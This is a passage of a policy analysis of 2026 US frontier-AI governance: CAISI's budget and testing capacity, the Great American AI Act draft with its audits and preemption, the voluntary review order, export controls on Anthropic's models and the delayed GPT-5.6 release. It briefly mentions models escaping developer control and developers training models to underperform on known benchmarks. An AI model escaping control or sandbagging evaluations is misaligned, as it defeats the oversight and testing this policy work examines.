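The UK AI Security Institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million a year, although US companies build most of the leading models. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. The House bill would raise CAISI's budget to about a quarter of the British institute's, and the administration's request would raise it to about a third. Only Obernolte's $100 million would give CAISI the larger budget.

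Staff numbers are harder to compare, because NIST's budget request does not list CAISI's employees separately. NIST's whole AI program had 93 positions in 2026, and the request would add 34 for CAISI. The new positions include 14 scientists and engineers for AI research and evaluation and two senior specialists in cyber offense, but none has the title of biologist. Most of the technical staff would earn about $144,000 or $169,000, far less than an AI company would offer them. Pay and benefits for the new staff would make up less than a third of the $16 million. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services.

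NIST expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the $16 million increase and four without it, which works out to $4 million for each extra evaluation. From 2029, it expects to publish 12 a year with the increase and five without it.

That is a crude measure, since the money also pays for the many tests that CAISI never publishes. The target doesn't specify whose models the reports must cover, so CAISI could meet it by publishing assessments of Chinese models alone.

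The number of models matters most when several arrive together. Suppose a full evaluation occupies one team for 40 days, as in the running example, and five developers each submit four models a year. That is 800 days of work, more than two teams could finish even if they worked every day of the year. Three teams would have enough capacity on average, but developers do not space their releases evenly. If four models arrived in the same week, the fourth would wait 40 days for a team and get its results on day 80.

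More money can also make each test more thorough. Running a simulated attack 30 times instead of 10 costs about three times as much in computing, but it makes testers much less likely to miss a rare success. Expert time is more expensive, and a center with only a few specialists who can probe a model by hand has to choose between studying one model closely and several briefly.

Speed is the hardest thing to improve with more money. Extra staff can test biology and cybersecurity at the same time, but they can't start until they have access to the model, and some attacks depend on what earlier attempts revealed. Doubling the budget won't halve a 40-day evaluation, but it might well shorten it to under 30 days, which would be enough to warn the developer of the example model before release.

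### Whether capacity or authority should come first

Supporters of more funding argue that the government must be able to measure AI systems before Congress can sensibly regulate them. On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 25 other organizations and universities asked House appropriators to increase NIST's AI funding. They described standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques as "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework". The signers included AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software trade association. OpenAI made a similar argument in its blueprint, which would delay its proposed compulsory tests until CAISI was ready.

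A tester with strong legal powers but little capacity might delay safe models because it hasn't had time to examine them, or approve dangerous ones because it doesn't know how to find the danger. Either mistake would also weaken the case for regulation. Building capacity first carries little of this risk and is useful under any regime Congress might later choose.

A warning does not stop a release, which is the weakness of this position. The example model shows how much each kind of improvement helps when the developer plans to publish the weights on day 30.

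| | Testers finish on day 40 | Testers finish on day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No power over release | People have been downloading the weights for ten days before anyone learns of the risk. | The developer learns of the risk five days before release and decides what to do. |
| Blocking power | Officials can order the developer to withdraw the model, but cannot recall the copies. | Officials can stop the release. |

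Legal authority adds little for a model with downloadable weights if the testers are slow. Faster testing helps a great deal if the developer is willing to act on a warning, and the record so far suggests that large American developers usually are. OpenAI, for example, quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent. But a company gives up much less by fixing a flaw in a product already on sale than by postponing a major launch while a competitor goes ahead, so its cooperation on small problems is weak evidence that it would agree to a delay.

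Waiting for capacity also creates a political problem. Congress has less reason to fund an agency that nobody has to use, and opponents of regulation can then cite the agency's lack of funding as proof that the government is not ready. Although CAISI had the support of the administration, the Science Committee and much of the industry in 2026, it ended the year with no permanent director and no budget increase.

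Fees on developers could help fund a mandatory program. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. Reviews became much faster. Five frontier developers could cover a $100 million budget for CAISI at $20 million each, a small expense for companies that spend billions on computing. A voluntary program can't easily charge such fees, because a developer that objects to the fee can stop taking part. However, an agency that depends on companies' fees may become reluctant to upset them. H.R. 9363 does not include such fees.

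On balance, there is a strong case for funding CAISI now, whatever one thinks about government approval, but a much weaker one for delaying every mandate until the center is ready. Congress could pass a testing requirement that takes effect in two or three years, giving CAISI time to hire staff and develop methods. A fixed date would give appropriators a deadline, which OpenAI's condition of "sufficient" capacity does not, and they would have to explain themselves if the testers still had no money when it arrived.

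## The Great American AI Act draft: audits and reporting in exchange for limits on state law

The bill to make CAISI permanent began as part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June 2026, the day after Altman's visit to Washington, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft also covers schools, layoffs and the sharing of cyber threat information, but the dispute was mostly about its plan to impose federal rules on frontier model developers for safety plans, incident reports and audits. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

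### Which developers the draft covers

The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the same number. A "frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A "large frontier developer" had more than $500 million. Most of the duties, including the audits, apply only to large frontier developers.

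Like Carson's thresholds, the revenue test would not cover a new company that built a dangerous model before earning much revenue. Even a company whose revenue passed $500 million in March would not count as large until the following January.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause the harm by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available.

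Because of that last condition, the draft's definition mostly excludes attacks that a person directs. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software and then directs the attack personally is providing the human oversight. The fear that Mythos raised in April was largely about attackers of this kind.

### Safety plans and incident reports

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework would explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, protects the model's weights from theft, and chooses whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would set its own risk thresholds, although the Commerce Department could write rules about them.

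This rulemaking power is one of the main differences from state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary by a legal researcher who works on AI safety, cites the framework that xAI published under California's law. The framework describes the company's practices only cursorily, yet California has no realistic way to demand more. With the rulemaking power, the Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for such documents.

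Smaller frontier developers would also have to publish a report whenever they released a new model or made a major change to an existing one. The report would include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details if they explained why.

Developers would also have to tell CAISI about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement. Incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that last phrase might cover every successful jailbreak, and users jailbreak popular models all the time. CAISI would need a rule that separates serious failures from routine ones, or it would spend its time reading reports of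 trivial jailbreaks.

The draft would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law from retaliation, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay. Bullock considers covering only violations a serious weakness, because much of what could go wrong at an AI company is legal. An engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but lawful training run would have no protection. A separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would cover such warnings.

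### Auditors with a federal license

The draft would create a licensing system for auditors, run by CAISI. Every large developer would have to hire one of these private "independent verification organizations" within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff. It would check whether the company was following its framework and, more ambitiously, whether the framework was good enough.

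"Good enough" means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would find that result alarming, and nobody could estimate either figure with much confidence.

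Auditors would also depend on the companies that hire them. Illinois's audit law has the same arrangement, and Bullock expects it to set off a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by revoking licenses. Under the draft, victims of a disaster could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

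The draft would turn CAISI from a body that runs voluntary tests into something close to a regulator, which Bullock reads as the reason it moves CAISI out of NIST. It authorizes $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, and CAISI could also collect fees from auditors and large developers and spend them without an appropriation. CAISI might not have a director until about five months after enactment, which would leave only seven months to write the rules and license the first auditors before the first audits were due.

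One clause could undermine enforcement of the draft's requirements. When a company gives CAISI information, the draft, like the later CAISI bill, bars governments from using it "to regulate an activity" of that company. But the clause covers a list of CAISI duties that includes collecting audit results and referring problems to prosecutors. A company facing a fine could therefore argue that nobody may use its audit against it. A court might well reject this argument because it would make enforcement nearly pointless, but Congress could easily prevent it by limiting the clause to information that companies provide voluntarily.

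### Whether anyone could stop a release

The draft's frontier-model rules do not require a developer to submit a model for government testing, and they do not let an official refuse a release because of a test result. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the draft's model testing program as voluntary in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the draft with state laws. The draft is weaker on testing than OpenAI's plan, which would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory, but stronger on auditing, because auditors under OpenAI's plan would come once a year and check only whether a company was following its safety rules.

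In the running example, we assume that a large developer gives CAISI access voluntarily and that an auditor had earlier judged the developer's safeguards adequate. We also assume that the draft covers this kind of cyber risk and that the auditor reverses that judgment as soon as the testers report.

| Day | What happens under the draft |
|---|---|
| 30 | The developer releases the model and publishes its own risk assessment. |
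| 40 | CAISI's testers report the serious cyber risk. The developer has no duty to fix it. |
| 47 | The auditor's deadline for telling CAISI that the safeguards are inadequate. |
| 54 | The developer's deadline for telling CAISI what it has done or plans to do, with the auditor's opinion on whether that is enough. |
| 55 | The developer's deadline for an incident report, if the finding counts as a failure of its safeguards. |
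| 68 | The developer's deadline for describing to the auditor the fixes it has made, "if any". |

The main problem is the phrase "if any". A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an auditor or open its records, but might owe nothing if it cooperated fully and then ignored the auditor's advice. Bullock wants Congress to write a clear penalty for ignoring that advice into the law, since courts have become skeptical of agencies that stretch general rulemaking powers.

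The draft still leaves one indirect way to stop a release. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to enforce it. If the framework promised that the company would never offer a model with a serious unfixed cyber flaw, a judge could plausibly order the company to withdraw the example model on day 41. The company could avoid such an order by promising less, or by revising the framework before the release, because the draft gives it 30 days after a change to publish the new version and justify it.

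The draft would require large developers to give one group of outsiders access to models with cybersecurity or software engineering abilities. Eligible maintainers of critical open-source software could use these models to find flaws, and could apply for federal grants. This would help with the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic reported in May. But the draft does not require developers to give maintainers access before everyone else, so attackers could start looking for the same flaws on the same day.

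### The state laws behind the draft

Much of the draft's frontier-model title comes from California's SB 53, which has been in force since the start of 2026. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and the draft repeats those words. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 call for frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. Illinois's governor had not yet signed SB 315 when the draft appeared. None of the three, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, makes a release depend on a government test.

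| | Deadline for incident reports | Highest fine | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | An anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Filings with the state on who owns the company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Independent audits, ownership filings and an internal channel |
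| The federal draft | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day | Audits every six months by licensed auditors |

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's fines may be less stringent than those in the state laws, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. But a month-long violation could cost a company $30 million under the draft, which would be harder to ignore than a single fine of $3 million. The state laws also apply some duties to frontier developers with little or no revenue, while the draft exempts those developers completely.

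State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and audits, and could sue under the federal law. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The safeguard is limited, though, because if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal outcome could end it.

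### What preemption would remove

The preemption clause would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a company does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and rules about how people offer or use AI after deployment. People could also still sue under common law.

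The draft's limits on state law are much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. But they would apply to the development of "any" AI model, however small, while the federal duties would apply only to a handful of rich companies. States would therefore give up their power over the development of models below the threshold and get no federal rules in return.

Trahan's office presents part of this as an advantage. It calls the three frontier-safety laws "federalized" because the draft has its own version of them. It lists two California laws as preempted. One requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data, and the office wanted to spare small companies and open-source developers that work. The other requires large AI services to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the draft would replace part of it with voluntary standards.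 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the bill does not distinguish between "federalization" and "preemption".

Bullock expects courts to read the clause more broadly than this list suggests. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to interpret it, and they have often looked at a state law's effects rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state rule about chatbots for children could fail in the same way if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock is unsure whether such chatbot laws would survive, but thinks parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws almost certainly would not.

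Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not yet written. If models become much more dangerous by 2028, state legislatures would probably want to respond, and the draft would prevent them from regulating development. Congress could act instead, but it passes AI laws far less easily than the states.

The sponsors' answer is the three-year limit, which Trahan's office says would force Congress "to remain engaged". It might work better than most expiry dates, because the audits and reporting duties would end on the same day as preemption. Companies would want Congress to renew preemption, and safety advocates would want it to renew the audits and reporting duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate.

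The start dates are less balanced, because states would have to stop enforcing their laws on the day the act took effect, while companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Preemption would last three years, but the main federal duties would last only two, with about four audits per company. Khan had warned about the same problem in OpenAI's plan. Leaving each state law in force until the matching federal duty begins would fix the problem in both.

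Even then, if a company challenged the audits, a court could strike them down and leave preemption in force with much less in exchange. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a sympathetic critique, points out that the draft does not address what happens if judges strike down part of it. Courts normally keep the rest of a law in force. The critique also identifies simpler drafting errors, including a passage that would lower the maximum fine for wire fraud if the criminal used AI.

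### How people responded

The Democrats who led their party's work on AI rejected the draft within hours. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who chaired the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. This was an unusually hard line to take on a document published to invite comments.

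Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had signed the Humans First letter, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws already did far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. His group had started running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft came out.

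Industry liked the single national standard more than the audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. The Lexington Institute was the most enthusiastic of the policy institutes. Its paper *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026) called the draft arguably the most important thing Congress had ever done on AI. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gave the supporters' main argument, that consistent national rules would help companies innovate and reduce the confusion of many state laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the draft, argued that fifty different state laws would make the country fall behind China, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's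 *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft also departed from the White House's position. Less than three months earlier, the administration had told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The draft would not create a new agency, but it would give an existing one broad power to make rules.

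Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that passing it as written would be worse than passing no bill. Bullock thought the federal government would eventually have to handle the most serious AI risks and needed years of practice first. Bullock would support a similar bill that replaced only the three frontier-safety laws, and expected most of the AI safety community to support or at least tolerate it. If the sponsors believed their preemption clause already went no further, they could amend it to say so. Trahan's office had signaled that it might strengthen the whistleblower and audit provisions, but the scope of preemption was the harder question, because preemption was the reason Obernolte had joined the negotiations.

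### From one draft to several bills

The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), reported that many observers doubted the draft could get out of committee. Obernolte planned to introduce parts of it as separate bills so that each House committee could approve its own section, according to UIDP (2026), a group that connects universities with companies. By mid-June, the Science Committee was ready to take up the draft's non-regulatory parts.

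The CAISI bill followed within days, with a fifth of the draft's annual funding and no audits or preemption of state law. Splitting the draft made the testing center easier to pass but ended the trade of audits for preemption, since Republicans could now support the center without accepting new duties for developers, and Democrats without giving up state laws. By 22 July Trahan had the text of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the licensed auditors and added the power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks.

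## The White House's voluntary review, and how it came to work like approval

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted to write CAISI into law without giving it any power over releases. The same day, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model. About three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

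### The signing that Trump called off

The White House first planned to issue the order on 21 May. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials.

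Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the AI industry that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slowing American developers and giving China the lead. The following week he wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. CGTN also reported that White House staff had believed he supported the order. An unnamed source explained the cancellation more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation."

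The draft would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that the wait was a real drawback in a fast-moving race, and they questioned whether CAISI had the resources to review so many models. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noted six model releases in a recent three-month span. At that rate, 90-day reviews would leave about six models under test at any time, and 30-day reviews about two. Ninety days is also longer than the eleven weeks between GPT-5.5's system card and the public launch of GPT-5.6, so consecutive OpenAI models would have overlapped in review.

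Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the main change was to cut the wait from 90 days to about a month. The leaked draft had already made participation voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing, so Sacks's main objection also applied to the signed order, although a shorter wait would do less harm if he was right.

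### What the order provides

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design the review. The law firm Latham & Watkins put the deadline at 1 August in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

The review applies to a "covered frontier model", which is defined by its skill at cyber tasks. The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks to measure that skill and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers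 may ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, but the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although Newsday described it as a month before public release. The developer and the government would choose these partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities could strengthen their defenses early. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else gets it.

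The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the design of the review. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI. The Treasury would also form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which might help with the backlog Mythos created. Frazier and Rozenshtein found the choice of the Treasury puzzling and suggested it might reflect Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy after the Mythos announcement.

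Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials could not cite the review as authority to stop a release, but they could still use a different law, because another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue merely because officials had ignored the clause against licensing.

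The order has no penalty for staying out of the review. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, warned that companies that stay out might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or early access to models as a trusted partner.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

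On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing national security, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was required to cut off foreign access to the two models, and that it disputed the order but had to take them offline.

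Fortune does not explain why an order about foreign access ended access for Americans too. One likely reason is that export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the US as an export. A company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's citizenship, and many of its American business customers employ foreigners.

Unlike the voluntary review, the controls had a legal basis. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law does not give the department a general power to decide what American companies may release to Americans, but in this case the controls had much the same effect. The administration used them to block particular models without a new law or a public standard for AI.

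### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company planned to release the model to everyone at once.

The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser then asked OpenAI to release its next model to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which cites a single unnamed source, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

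OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman called the limited release "bad news" on X and said that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as possible. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared the launch.

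| Date | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts showing GPT-5.6 to officials | OpenAI's own choice |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review | Presidential authority over federal agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's models | Export controls |
| By 25 June | Two White House offices ask OpenAI to limit its launch | A request, with no legal order |
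| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | OpenAI's agreement to the request |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI announces a public launch, and reports say the Commerce Department has cleared it | No licensing law |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI's own decision, after the go-ahead |

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, though The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) described a "monthlong standoff". Officials were concerned about the model's cyber capabilities. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* explains that they wanted intelligence agencies to find possible threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. It adds that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the criteria were unclear.

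OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. The difference matters because a company that only tells the government who its customers are still chooses them.

These events did not follow the process set out in the order. The agencies had not finished designing the voluntary review, and the two White House offices and the Commerce Department had only consulting roles in it. The idea of releasing a model to trusted partners first comes from the order, but it does not give officials a say in when the partners' exclusive access ends.

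### The example model under the order and in practice

Suppose the example model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model, and its developer volunteers for the review. The second column below assumes that officials treat the model as they treated GPT-5.6.

| Day | The order as written | The practice with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the government access. | The developer gives the government access. |
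| 30 | The developer can release the model to partners, or to everyone. | At the White House's request, the developer releases the model to about 20 approved companies. |
| 40 | The testers report the serious cyber risk. The developer decides what to do. | The testers report the risk before the public has the model. Officials can withhold their go-ahead until the developer fixes it. |
| 43 | The order has no further step. | If the testers had found nothing serious, officials might have cleared the model by now, as they cleared GPT-5.6 after 13 days. |

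For this model, the practice protects the public better than the order does, because it gives the testers the extra ten days they need and lets officials act on the result. But the developer has no deadline to rely on after day 30 and no published standard for what counts as fixed.

The developer could also refuse the request and release the model to everyone on day 30. The Commerce Department might respond with export controls, as it did with Anthropic. Those controls could force a company to shut down a model that it runs on its own computers. They would do little about downloadable weights, because export rules generally exempt already-published software and technology. The threat is therefore weakest against developers that release their weights, although they can do the most lasting harm.

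### Whether this was licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration created the functional equivalent of a licensing system by deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early, and when companies could release them to the public. Its claim is about the combined effect of these steps, not any single one. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

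OpenAI, by contrast, called its own case voluntary, and the dates support part of its account. It started showing GPT-5.6 to officials around late May, before the order or the export controls existed, so sharing the model early appears to have been a free choice.

Delaying the public launch was less clearly voluntary. OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline, and Altman made clear he would have preferred an open launch. OpenAI also did not want government previews to become a permanent requirement, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 rollout to trusted partners following US government request*. The think tank infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It was preparing for a stock market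 listing, it sold services to the Pentagon, and it had just asked Congress to make testing compulsory.

The agencies did not finish designing the voluntary review until August, so the Center for American Progress goes too far if it means that Anthropic suffered for staying out of it. The administration may, however, have held Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon against the company. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

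A better test of whether this was licensing is what would have happened if officials had done nothing. Before the White House made its request, OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone unless officials objected, which is how a blocking power works. After OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the company held the model back from the public until officials gave a go-ahead, so for those 13 days the arrangement worked like approval.

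The voluntary review was still not a licensing system for the whole industry. Under a licensing law, a developer knows which models need permission and can usually appeal a refusal, but in the summer of 2026 a developer could not know whether officials would step in. The review was probably worse than licensing for companies whose releases drew intervention, though it was less burdensome for the rest. The evidence is also limited to two cases in one month, and neither shows what would happen to a developer that openly refused a request to delay.

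Companies sometimes hold back models for their own reasons too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press story by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, and that this sometimes meant not training a model. The story mentions no government request. A delay therefore doesn't prove government pressure, although OpenAI's own statement leaves little doubt that such pressure delayed GPT-5.6.

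Later events gave both sides of the May argument some support. Sacks had warned that voluntary review could become licensing, and within five weeks a leading company was waiting for a government go-ahead. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without settled rules the government would seek access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, a situation they described, in Dean Ball's words, as "opaque and essentially lawless." Their explanation fits the events better, because the order's process was not ready and the officials did not use it. Canceling the order would not have ended the Commerce Department's power over exports or stopped the White House from asking for delays.

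The secrecy also makes political favors possible. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration picks the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee, or delays a company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family goes ahead. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, had warned that officials could use the choice of partners to favor some companies over others, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks.

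The think tank wants the government to remain able to restrict models. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear, temporary power to block them, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. One of the bills of late 2026 would go further and write approval into law.

### The unpublished framework and the senators' letter

The agencies reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review in early August, close to the deadline, but the administration did not publish it. The order calls for classified benchmarks but not for a classified framework. There are good reasons to hide the benchmarks, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test it knew. But the administration could have published the procedure, the protections for companies' secrets and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the tests.

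On 4 August Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and other senators wrote to the administration objecting to case-by-case decisions. They asked for information about the framework and for public rules. Published rules would help developers know when they could release a model, and help others check that officials applied the same standard to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The letter did not bind the administration, and the framework was still secret in September. The Center for American Progress wanted hearings on the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as soon as Congress returned from its August recess, or in the next Congress if the current one was afraid of upsetting the administration. At a hearing, Congress could at least find out which official approved GPT-5.6 and what the tests had found.

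### The September accord

Trump moved from reviewing particular models to getting promises from companies about how they would run themselves. On 29 September, at the White House, he signed an accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

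The companies each voluntarily agreed to put strong internal controls in place, have an internal team monitor model safety, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the controls would include protections to keep models from accessing systems they were not meant to reach. None of these steps is a government test or a government decision about release, so the accord would change the outcome for the example model only through the developer's own controls.

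Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, an Axios article by Basu (2026), summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, was more favorable and thought the accord tried to balance regulation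 with room for innovation, including in safety.

The accord left open the possibility of a law, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Yet on the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He had given much the same reason in May for postponing the order.

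Trump said he opposed rules that would apply to every developer, but his officials were willing to restrict particular models when they saw a danger. That combination gave officials a great deal of discretion and companies very little protection if officials used it badly.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In early October, Trump chose four officials to oversee the accord. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the new body had no statutory authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

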